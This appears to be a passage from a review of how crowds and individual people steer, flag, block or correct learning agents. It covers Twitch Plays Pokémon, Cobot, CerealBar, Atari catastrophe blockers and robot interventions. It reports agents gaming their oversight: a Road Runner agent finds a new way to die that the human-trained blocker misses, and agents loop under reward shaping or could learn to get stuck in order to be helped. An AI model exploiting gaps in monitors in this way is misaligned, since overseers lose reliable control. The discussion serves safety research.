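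Pescetelli and colleagues suggest this happened because the operators couldn't keep up with the chat or because they deliberately chose commands that moved the story forward. Timing was also a problem, because roughly the first 40% of the messages between two commands still referred to the earlier one. Operators also sometimes chose one of two popular suggestions and sent the other later, when the crowd had moved on. Viewers noticed, and one complained that "nobody said to make tea". They were more forgiving if the command had at least some support in the chat.

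Both crowds completed all ten missions. This is weak evidence for crowd control, since an operator who ignores the majority can rescue a crowd that is stuck. Pescetelli and colleagues propose replacing the operator with a program that keeps a running score for each suggestion. Every message adds α/√(d + β) to its suggestion's score, where d is the message's age and α and β are constants. With their value for β, and if the program measures time in milliseconds, a message loses half its weight after 15 seconds. They have not shown that this program would direct a performer better than the operators did, because they tested such rules mainly by how well the rules predicted the operators' commands.

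*Twitch Plays Pokémon* was far larger. In February 2014, an anonymous programmer connected the game Pokémon Red to the chat of a live video stream, so that anyone could control the character by typing one of seven commands. Aleta and Moreno (2018), in *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, analysed the chat records. More than a million people took part and finished the game in 17 days, whereas one person playing alone needs about 26 hours.

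At first the game used direct input, like Legion's *mob*. It could carry out only one command at a time and ignored those that arrived during a move, so each step was in effect a random draw in which popular commands were more likely to be chosen. This is a serious problem when a single wrong step undoes many good ones. On one path, the character had to walk along a ledge, and any "down" command made it fall and start again. If 10% of the commands are "down", the chance of getting through twenty steps without one is 12%. The crowd spent over 15 hours on an area that takes less than two minutes to cross by the best route.

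The video also reached viewers 20 to 30 seconds late. Aleta and Moreno simulated a crowd that saw the game 25 seconds late and always sent the best command for the position on screen. The character got stuck in a loop and never escaped. When 1% of the players sent random commands, it escaped after almost 3,000 hours on average, and it escaped fastest when about 40% did. Their later journal version, *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019), reports similar results for delays of 20 and 30 seconds. Agreement does harm in this model because everyone makes the same error at the same moment. Randomness helps only by breaking the loop, and a shorter delay would work much better.

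On the sixth day, after the crowd had been stuck in a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the programmer introduced voting. The game carried out the most popular command every 10 seconds, and soon every 5. Players could also vote for a string of up to nine commands, so the crowd could agree on a short plan instead of one step. Voting on strings addresses the problem that ruined Legion's spreadsheet, although it is harder for players to agree on the same string than on the same key.

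Many players hated the slower game. They protested by sending "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly. These messages rose from 4 a minute to more than 300 in about three minutes. They stalled the game for over eight minutes, and the programmer withdrew the change. Two hours later, players could vote on the rules. The game switched to voting, or "democracy", when democracy's share of the vote rose above 75%, and returned to direct input, or "anarchy", when that share fell below 25%. The programmer later changed these thresholds to 80% and 50%.

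Of the nearly 400,000 people who voted on the rules, 54% supported only democracy, 28% supported only anarchy and 18% supported each at least once. Yet the crowd played most of the game under anarchy. One reason was the high threshold, since those who supported only democracy made up just 66% of the voters who never changed sides. Democracy's supporters also stopped voting on the rules once they had won and began voting on moves, which let the anarchists switch the game back.

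The crowd did accept democracy for the puzzle and for the safari zone, where the character can take only a limited number of steps. Wrong moves have serious consequences in both places, so players seem to have understood when voting was useful. But since they used it mainly in difficult places, we can't tell from the records how much faster or slower it made the game overall.

### Why flags are easier to combine

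Suggested actions have to fit together over time, but flags mostly do not. In the earlier example of a crowd split over which side of an obstacle to pass, successive votes could steer the robot into the obstacle. If the agent chooses left by itself and the crowd only flags mistakes, both halves of the crowd can accept the choice. The agent's route can stay coherent even when different workers form the majority from one second to the next, because the agent plans the route and the workers only judge whether each step is a mistake.

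Flagging works only if workers flag moves that are bad, not moves that differ from their own plan. Otherwise, when the crowd is evenly split between two plans, half will press "wrong" whichever one the agent follows. The instructions should therefore tell workers to flag only dangerous or wasteful moves. Even then, workers may copy each other, press too late or make the same errors. None of these experiments compared flags with suggestions on the same task, so the advantage of flags is inferred from how voting on suggestions failed.

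A system could use both signals. Lasecki and colleagues mention, but did not test, having some workers control the interface while a separate group votes on whether they are doing a good job. The controlling worker could follow one plan, as under *leader*, and the voters could remove that worker by raising several flags, without waiting for the agreement weights to change. If a learning agent replaced the controlling worker, the voters would be flagging the agent's mistakes.

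*Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (2017) describes another division, for simulated robots on a Twitch stream. Viewers type commands such as "jump", and every three minutes the most popular one becomes the robots' command for the next three. Each robot then appears for 30 seconds, and viewers type "y" or "n" to judge how it acts under that command. The crowd thus votes on a goal and flags individual attempts to reach it. Viewers also type the first letter of the robot's colour to identify it, but network delay can still assign a judgement to the wrong robot.

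## Experiments in which the signals train the agent

The agents in the steering experiments didn't learn from the crowd, so those experiments can't show whether flags and suggestions make an agent better at its task. Studies that do train the agent use a crowd for redundancy or coverage. With redundancy, several people judge the same action so that their errors can cancel out. With coverage, people judge different actions so that the agent gets feedback on more of them.

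Suppose five workers, each right 80% of the time, can give 1,000 verdicts together. If all five judge the same 200 moves, a majority vote gives the agent about 188 correct labels and 12 wrong ones. If each judges different moves, the agent gets about 800 correct labels and 200 wrong ones.

An agent that learns from many examples may do better with the larger, noisier set of labels, since one wrong label has little effect on it. Having several workers label the same action is more useful when a single wrong label can do damage, for instance by stopping a robot. Some overlap also helps to identify unreliable workers. In a very small game the two approaches differ less, because the agent returns to the same positions so often that workers judge the same move in different games.

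### One simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise, their policy-shaping algorithm, with a single simulated teacher. They used Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two pellets and one ghost, and Frogger on a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The Pac-Man rewards were +500 for winning, −500 for losing, +10 for each pellet and −1 for each time step. A person had labelled the best action in every state beforehand, and a program used these labels to answer "right" or "wrong". The researchers could therefore set how often the teacher responded and how often it was correct.

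They compared Advise with methods that turn feedback into points. Reward shaping adds the points to the game's own reward. Action biasing keeps them in a separate table and uses them only when the agent chooses a move. The scores below measure the reward collected over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the reward from learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, feedback on half of moves, 80% correct | Frogger, feedback on half of moves, 80% correct |
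|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise was clearly the best method with perfect feedback, but not always with imperfect feedback. Its main advantage was that bad feedback did little harm. In one Pac-Man test with unreliable feedback, Advise scored −0.01, about the same as learning alone, while a fourth method, which switched between the teacher's advice and the agent's own policy, scored −2.87. With reward shaping, Frogger agents could get stuck in endless loops when a flag was worth more than one point, and Pac-Man agents sometimes moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost approached.

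Advise also needed less adjustment when the game grew. In a version of Frogger with 33,360 states, it still sped up learning, while the other methods made almost no difference at their old settings. Advise needs a reasonable estimate of the teacher's consistency, C. When the true value was 0.8 and the algorithm assumed 0.55, the feedback hardly helped. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially if feedback is rare.

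Yamagata and colleagues extended the test to eight simulated trainers, each of whom commented on 20% of Pac-Man's moves. The agent learned faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer. However, if the trainers chose their moments independently, at least one commented on 83% of moves and at least two on about half, so the group provided both coverage and redundancy. Separating their effects would require comparing the group with a single trainer who gave as many verdicts as all eight together.

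### Asking about the moves the agent is unsure of

Erskine and colleagues tried to make each verdict more useful by choosing which moves to ask about. After each game, their program calculates the probability that each move the agent made was the best one available. It calculates this from the trainers' earlier flags and the agent's own estimates of how much reward each move will bring, treating an estimate as less certain if the agent has seldom tried the move.

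It then turns p into a measure of uncertainty, H:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

H = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′)

Here N is the number of available moves. The first line is needed because ordinary entropy for a yes-or-no question is highest at 50%, while an agent that has not learned which of four exits is best gives each one a probability of 25%. With the correction, H for four moves is 1 at a probability of 25%, 0.81 at 50% and 0.22 at 90%. H is also low for a move that is almost certainly bad, such as 0.19 at a probability of 1%. The program asks the trainers about the moves with the highest H.

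In the grid games, four simulated trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 answered the questions. Besides Pac-Man, the agent played Taxi, where it delivers a passenger, and Frozen Lake, where it crosses a grid without falling into holes. The Frozen Lake maps ranged from an open one with many routes to a maze where the agent had to pass through narrow gaps.

Erskine and colleagues also tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The agent repeatedly chose one of six insulin doses and had to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Five simulated trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, each answered about 10% of the time.

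In the table, the game scores are areas under the learning curve, so a higher number means faster learning. The glucose figures are percentages of time in the target range.

| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
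| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, virtual child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose, virtual adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose, virtual adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from getting any feedback, rather than from choosing which questions to ask. For the virtual adult, random questions added about 20 percentage points and choosing them added another 8. In Pac-Man, random questions accounted for three quarters of the gain. On Frozen Lake, the agent learned almost nothing without feedback.

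Choosing the questions helped most when few routes led to success. It raised the score by 38% on the hardest Frozen Lake map but by only 1% on the easy one. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many moves are good, an agent can be unsure which is best even though the choice matters little. That would also explain why choosing the questions made little difference in Taxi, where an agent can succeed in many ways.

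The glucose figures are averages over all 2,000 training episodes, so they include the agent's early mistakes. Even so, the best agent left the virtual adult's glucose outside the target range 11% of the time. The tests covered three of the simulator's 30 virtual people, and the trainers' knowledge came from an existing insulin-dosing program.

No human gave feedback in these experiments, which Erskine and colleagues list as a limitation. The simulated trainers were equally reliable on every move, while real people may be least reliable on the moves that are hard for the agent. The researchers also kept the number of trainers fixed within each task, so the results don't show how much a larger crowd would help.

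The learning algorithm, tabular Q-learning, is another limitation. It stores a separate value for each action in each state, so a flag on one position gives the agent no information about a nearly identical position. This works on a small grid, and for glucose the researchers divided each measurement into a few ranges. The full arcade version of Pac-Man has far too many possible screens for such a table.

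### A chat program with 254 teachers

Real crowds have been training agents since at least 2000. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, a program in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. Cobot spent most of its time in a busy public room with five to twenty users. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call or staying silent. Any user could respond by typing "reward" or "punish". Hugging Cobot also counted as a reward and spanking it as a punishment, but both carried less weight.

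Everyone in the room saw each action Cobot took and could reward or punish it, but few did. In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately instead of combining the responses by voting. Cobot then chose its actions from a mixture of the policies it had learned for the users present. This suited a setting where people had different tastes and there was no correct answer. It also limited the influence of very active users, such as the one the paper calls User M, who supplied 594 of the responses (19%).

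Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for User M, and it started many more of them when User M was in the room. For another active user, it raised the probability of commenting on the social scene from 11% to 38%. For most people, it learned no strong preference because they had given little feedback. The experiment didn't compare Cobot with a version that didn't learn, but the change in its behaviour when particular users arrived is good evidence that their feedback had an effect.

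The weighted voting discussed earlier would have rated User M as unreliable for having unusual taste. The same problem could arise in a crowd watching Pac-Man if some workers prefer a safe, slow route and others a fast, risky one. Voting on routes would then impose the majority's taste on everyone.

The average reward per action fell over the five months even though Cobot was learning. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to people getting bored with actions they had once enjoyed and to satisfied users no longer responding. The two most closely studied users both gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. In an oversight system, a falling number of flags could therefore mean either that the agent has improved or that the workers have lost interest.

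### Twenty-six people judging the same games

In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, 26 volunteers separately judged the same recorded Pac-Man moves. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. The researchers used Advise to train a separate agent on each person's feedback, with C set to 0.7. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning on each of two boards.

| Source of feedback | Smaller gain from feedback (board 2) | Larger gain from feedback (board 3) |
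|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

All the agents eventually learned to win, so the feedback mainly helped them learn sooner. Even one person's judgments on a few minutes of play made a clear difference.

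Telling people that silence would mean "no mistake" made their feedback less useful, perhaps because the instructions changed what counted as an error. The instructions were to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when sure it had taken the best action, so even a good move could be marked "bad". The other group reserved "bad" for serious mistakes, and its feedback was nearly as useful as that of people with no instructions about silence. This supports asking a crowd to flag clear mistakes instead of every move that wasn't the best.

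Each of these two groups had only 13 people. The published confidence intervals treat the 390 learning runs in each group as independent, but each group's runs all depend on the same 13 people, so the intervals make the difference look more certain than it is.

Whatever the instructions, agents learned best when they took silence as approval, as described earlier.

Since everyone judged the same recorded moves, the researchers could have combined several people's verdicts and compared the resulting agent with those trained by individuals. They did not, so the study shows that ordinary people can teach an agent, but not that a group teaches it better than one person does.

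### When five advisers did no better than one

In *Human Guided Ensemble Learning in StarCraft*, Verstraeten, Jaspers and colleagues compared a group of advisers with a single adviser. Their agent controlled one fighter against one enemy in the strategy game StarCraft. The enemy could attack only at close range, so the best plan was to move down, then right, and shoot from behind some trees.

Five advisers sat apart and watched the same slowed-down game. They could press a button to approve the current action but could not mark mistakes. Each adviser's approval trained a separate sub-agent. The sub-agents ranked the possible actions, and the system took the one with the highest total rank. The advisers helped for the first 5 of 200 episodes, and the agent learned alone after that.

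The agent learned fastest with a single expert adviser. With five experts, it eventually did very slightly better than with one, but took longer to reach that level. Two groups of non-experts brought no clear improvement over learning without advice, and one of the groups slowed the agent down.

Verstraeten and colleagues attribute part of this to how the agent generalised. It treated its horizontal and vertical positions as separate features, so approval for moving right in one place also made the agent more likely to move right elsewhere at the same height. One adviser could compensate by timing the approval carefully, but five advisers would have had to switch from approving "down" to approving "right" at about the same moment. The slowest group also shared the advising most equally. In the other two groups, one or two people gave most of the advice, which may have made the signals more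 consistent.

This is only weak evidence against using several people. There were three groups with nine trials each, and results varied a lot between runs. The experts were five of the paper's authors. Because people could use the button only to express approval, it also worked more like a vote for a plan than a flag.

Even a large audience may provide little redundancy. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) reports on an early version of the Twitch robot project described above. Over 22 days, viewers typed commands and judged each simulated robot's attempt to obey them.

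The audience gave 7,503 verdicts on 6,388 attempts, so at least 83% of the attempts received only one verdict, even though everyone was watching the same robot. The robots moved at random and learned nothing during the stream. Anetsberger and Bongard later trained a model on the records to predict how the audience would respond to a jump.

The later version, in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, did let viewers influence the robots while watching them. The software repeatedly compared two robots by how well viewers thought they obeyed and how much viewers liked them. If one robot was ahead on both measures and had not needed more trials, the software replaced the other with a slightly altered copy of the better one. This is a form of evolution in which the crowd's verdicts determine which behaviours survive. The paper's main findings are about how well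 a program could predict those verdicts, so they do not show that the robots became more obedient.

### Some workers flag and others correct

In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) had one group of workers flag mistakes and another correct them. Their agent operated in a block world similar to Minecraft and followed typed commands such as "dig a moat around the fort". One part of the agent translated the command into a small program, and other parts recognised objects and carried out the task.

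The training loop worked as follows:

1. A worker typed a command and watched what the agent did.
2. The page asked whether the agent had carried out the task, understood the command and recognised the objects.
3. If the worker reported a misunderstanding, the system sent the command to a second group of workers, who wrote the correct translation by answering a few short questions at a time.
4. The system retrained the agent and put the new version online for the next round.

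The first group supplied flags and the second supplied suggestions, without the time pressure of live control. Each worker in the first group judged the agent's response to their own commands, so the group covered more responses but did not provide multiple judgments of the same one.

When workers reported a misunderstanding, they were right 89% of the time, but they reported only about 43% of the misunderstandings that the researchers knew of. They also flagged roughly 2% of the commands that the agent had understood. They were much more cautious than the worker imagined earlier, who catches 80% of mistakes and flags 5% of good actions. Workers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report as misunderstandings but blamed them on a different part of the agent.

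If three workers with these rates watched the same command, and their errors were independent, at least one would report a misunderstanding 81% of the time. False flags would rise to about 6%, but the second group would catch them while writing the translations. This would require three times as many people to watch.

Over 22 rounds, the part that translated commands became steadily more accurate than the original on the commands that workers typed. It became less accurate on an older set of commands, which people had written without seeing the agent, but additional training on the older material largely restored its accuracy. Sun and colleagues at first trained only on commands that the agent got wrong. This caused problems, so they added the commands it got right. An agent that learns only from flags may run a similar risk of getting worse at things it already does well.

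Four rounds of changes to the interface reduced the cost of finding one misunderstanding by 71%. The biggest improvement came when the page began showing what the agent was doing and required workers to say whether each command had succeeded before they could continue. Later, the researchers lowered the base pay and added a bonus for varied commands, which raised both workers' total pay and the number of errors found per dollar. These figures are approximate because the changes were made one after another and the original design had only 17 completed tasks. Still, a required answer seems to work better than an optional button when the task can pause.

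### One judge for each game

The largest of these studies, *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), trained an agent on live feedback, with at most one person judging each action. It used a game called CerealBar, in which two players move around a shared world and collect matching sets of cards. A human leader typed instructions for the agent to follow. While the agent moved, the leader could press a positive or negative button at any time, or stop the agent if it was going badly wrong.

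Suhr and Artzi had qualified 108 workers. Over eleven rounds, workers played 3,368 games and gave 46,573 instructions, at a cost of about $16,000. After each round, the researchers retrained the agent on all the data collected so far. They had first trained it on 8,790 instructions from games between two people.

To match feedback to actions, the software subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time, added up the presses for each action and kept only the sign of the total. This gave a signal for 63% of actions. If an action had no signal, the software usually copied the signal from the next action that had one, up to eight steps later, because a person may not realise that a turn was wrong until the agent has moved some way in the new direction. This raised the share to 82%. About 7% of the signals were wrong.

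This method turns flags into rewards but sets the discount factor to zero, so the agent considers only the feedback on its current action. That avoids the problem described earlier, in which an agent gains points overall by making a mistake and then earning praise for repairing it. The method also gives less weight to old feedback on actions that the agent has become less likely to take. If the probability of an action has fallen from 40% to 10%, the old feedback counts a quarter as much. Without this adjustment, repeated criticism of an action the agent now rarely takes could cause very large changes to its policy.

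The share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Part of this gain could have come from players learning to give clearer instructions. Suhr and Artzi therefore put the first and last agents online at the same time, without telling players which one they had. The first agent scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%. This difference of 13 percentage points is strong evidence that most of the improvement came from training.

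Unlike Cobot's users, the leaders kept responding as the agent improved. Positive feedback rose from 45% to 60% of actions, while negative feedback fell from 10% to 5%. The leaders needed the agent's help to score points and knew their feedback would train it, which probably kept them involved.

A second experiment compared several versions of the method over five rounds. Copying feedback to earlier actions made learning a little faster at first, but the version without copying soon caught up. Leaving out negative feedback did more harm, even though such feedback was rare. By the fourth round, the agent trained only on positive feedback scored 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the agent trained on both.

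An agent with about a quarter of the initial training data improved from 34.8% to 64.2%. Live feedback can therefore help a weak agent too, but teaching it is frustrating. Players rated only 2% of their games with its first version positively. The experiment also compared feedback with demonstrations by giving one agent additional games between two people instead of feedback. Feedback worked about as well and needed only one person per game.

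Having several people judge each action would probably have helped this system little at first. If three people had judged every action and made independent errors, a majority vote would have reduced the share of wrong signals from 7% to about 1.4%. But for the same amount of labour, the agent would have received feedback on only a third as many games. Feedback on more games also had a limited benefit, since progress slowed after the sixth round. Suhr and Artzi suspect that the agent's neural network had reached the limit of what it could learn, in which case more or cleaner feedback would not have helped much.

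## Studies in which people stop the agent or take over

In the CerealBar study, live feedback changed the agent's policy only between rounds, after the mistakes had already happened. That is acceptable in a card game, but if a mistake could injure someone or wreck a machine, a person has to block the action before the agent carries it out.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent could learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. They chose three Atari games and declared one outcome in each to be a catastrophe. Training had three stages:

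1. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, seeing each action before the agent carried it out. If the action was catastrophic, the person blocked it. The game then received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers used these decisions to train a "blocker", an image classifier that predicts whether the person would have blocked a given action.
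3. The blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two of the paper's authors watched the agent play. They needed no skill at the games, because the researchers chose catastrophes that one safe move at the last moment could prevent. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

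| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | One per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without supervision |

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for causing them.

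For comparison, the researchers stopped blocking another agent after the first stage and only penalised its catastrophes, which became rarer but never stopped. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten what the penalties taught it as it kept training without making the mistake. Even an agent that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. This fell to about once in 330 games when the researchers switched off learning, and to zero when they also stopped the agent from choosing moves at random. If a crowd's flags are used only to train the agent, the crowd therefore can't safely leave when the mistakes stop.

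In Road Runner, agents often learn to die at the right moment so they can replay part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2. An early blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, running along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The blocker failed to detect the danger, presumably because this position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level.

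The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level. A few wrong labels usually do little harm in a large training set, but here the agent gained points from any gap they left in the blocker. Several people labelling the same frames could have found such errors sooner, because their disagreements would have shown which frames to check.

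### How much watching it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

total time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the blocker had to learn to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and it needed 120 examples of catastrophes. A person needed 0.8 seconds for each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples comes to about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes were this frequent only because an untrained agent keeps making the mistake. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, they occurred about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 111 days without a break.

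In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human labour, though at 0.8 seconds a frame it would take two and a half years. They concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

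More people would shorten the wait but would not reduce the work. The table applies the formula to the 111-day case.

| Who watches | Time until the blocker is ready to train | Total labour |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 111 days | 2,667 hours |
| 100 people, each watching a separate copy of the game | 27 hours | 2,667 hours |
| 100 people in groups of five, watching 20 copies | 5.6 days | 13,333 hours |

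At the rates Legion paid, 2,667 hours would cost roughly $5,000 to $14,000, and groups of five would cost five times as much. The shorter wait also depends on running many copies at once, because a game can't move on until somebody has judged the current action. It is easy to run many copies of an Atari game, but a hundred people each watching a robot would need a hundred robots.

The other way to save labour is to show people more catastrophes per hour. A hundred untrained Pong agents would produce the 120 examples in under three minutes, but these would all be mistakes from early in training, and the Road Runner agent found its new way of dying only after 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting people rest while the agent is far from danger. The program that calls them back must detect every new danger, which is much the same problem as building a perfect blocker.

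### When people take over, and how well they do it

Many recent intervention studies use robots, usually with one trained person supervising one machine. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a total of 24 training runs. According to the paper, they intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding that people take over when progress stalls partly reflects those instructions.

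Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after that action by the number after the best available action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. People demonstrating the task from the start averaged 1.91, but people correcting the robot averaged 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

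These scores may be somewhat unfair, because a trained policy served as the judge. A person who grasps an object from the left may score badly if that policy has learned to grasp from the right. But *ROVE* (2026) found a similar problem with a humanoid robot. A supervisor paused the robot when it seemed about to fail, and a second person wearing motion-capture equipment matched their pose to the robot's before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hands back or needed time to adjust. A policy that copied their corrections also hesitated, and did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations.

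Q-OIL, an algorithm by Teegavarapu and colleagues, uses corrections mainly as hints about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the reward for every step a person controlled. But learning agents usually value an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so the bonus also raises the value of the moves before the takeover. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, the bonus is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and a person corrects ten steps in a row. The move that prompted the takeover would gain about 0.95 points, almost as much as finishing the task, so the agent would learn to get stuck in order to be helped.

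Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates:

task value = r + γ × (task value of the next action)

optimistic value = r + b + γ × (task value of the next action)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and b is zero when the robot acts by itself. The agent learns to prefer actions with a high optimistic value. Both formulas use the task value for future steps. The task value contains no bonus, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of the moves before the takeover. With a simulated supervisor, this version worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

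When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never succeeded. The person supervising the training took control 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method.

### Simulated supervisors can pick the wrong winner

Researchers often test algorithms on simulated supervisors because human ones are slow and expensive. To see whether this leads to the right conclusions, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms on two tasks and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. One took over at random as often as people did, one reacted to single bad actions, and one usually took over when the robot's estimated chances of success had not improved enough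 over the last few steps.

Only the supervisor based on progress exactly reproduced the human ranking of the six algorithms. The supervisor that reacted to bad actions favoured an algorithm that copies corrections, while random takeovers favoured one that adds them to its stored experience. A random ranking of six algorithms would match the human one with a probability of 1 in 720. However, the human ranking is based on four people, and another four might have produced a different one.

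The progress-based supervisor was still poor at predicting individual takeovers. It identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its own takeovers matched theirs. A simulation can therefore rank algorithms correctly without reproducing a particular person's behavior. The result also casts some doubt on the comparisons of flag-based methods described earlier, most of which used simulated trainers whose errors were purely random.

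### Pooling corrections from many robots

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trained shared policies on up to 96 robots, but pooled human corrections from at most 16 robots in any one run. To provide these corrections, an operator watched each robot and took over when necessary. The researchers kept corrections only from successful attempts, and only stretches of about a second in which the operator had controlled every action. They also dropped the beginning of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate.

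The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded in 120 attempts on two robots that had not contributed data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets supplied more corrections.

| Task | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 86% | 91% | 98% | – |
| Folding clothes | 77% | 81% | 86% | – |
| Charging a phone | 1% | 59% | 59% | – |
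| Assembling a stool | 2% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Packaging a phone | 2% | 33% | 65% | 68% |

Before any corrections, the robots had assembled the stool 63% of the time, so corrections from a single robot nearly eliminated this ability, while corrections from four robots improved it. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy adapted too closely to one robot and one operator's habits. That supports collecting corrections from several people, but the study can't separate the effect of more operators from that of more robots and more data. The later plateaus and the drop on the stool may have occurred because the staff could closely watch only a limited number of robots.

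After this stage, people stopped correcting the robots. They only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the software took about three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searched successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments. With 96 robots, the success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79% to 98%.

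Two methods that kept using human corrections did worse on this task. One trained on a single robot and reached 85%, and the other learned from stored fleet data and reached 75%. But they had far less new experience, about 40 and 458 attempts respectively, compared with 9,834 in the 96-robot run. With only eight robots, the method without corrections reached 71%, below its starting point. Success and failure labels seem able to replace corrections when there are many robots, and an online worker could judge from a video whether a phone is properly packed.

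The operators' skill varied by person and by task. When six of them performed the tasks by remote control, their success rates for packaging a phone ranged from 25% to 95%. The operator with the 25% rate arranged the flowers successfully in all 20 attempts, while one with a 95% rate did so in only 60% of attempts, so a single reliability score for each person would have been inaccurate for both.

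### Moving the decision to software

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate program to decide when a robot needs help and what kind. The program can leave the robot's own policy in control, steer the arm back toward a recorded successful demonstration, or run a script of prepared movements. Unlike the Atari blocker, which copied a person's decisions, it learns the value of each option from the rewards that follow, minus a small penalty for giving help. It must sometimes leave the robot to act alone, since otherwise it might never detect that the robot had improved.

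Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% in a standard method where an operator makes the corrections. The trained policies succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 84% for the standard method. A person stayed to handle emergencies, which occurred mainly early in training.

The robot still needed a lot of help, with the software and the human supervisor together controlling 56% of the steps. The helpers also took human work to build. Without the script of movements, the robot never learned either of the two tasks the researchers tested this on. Replacing the learned choice between helpers with fixed probabilities had a much smaller effect, reducing success from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other. The system therefore suits tasks where somebody can program a recovery in advance, and people are most needed for failures nobody has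 anticipated.

### Removing one person's influence

A person whose corrections went into a shared policy may later withdraw consent or turn out to have been wrong. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) used simulations to study how to undo such corrections. In their main task, a robot delivers an object through one of two gaps in a wall, and scripted users with different preferences take turns correcting it. Because the users are programs, the researchers could rerun the experiment without one of them to get the policy the robot would have learned if that user had never taken part.

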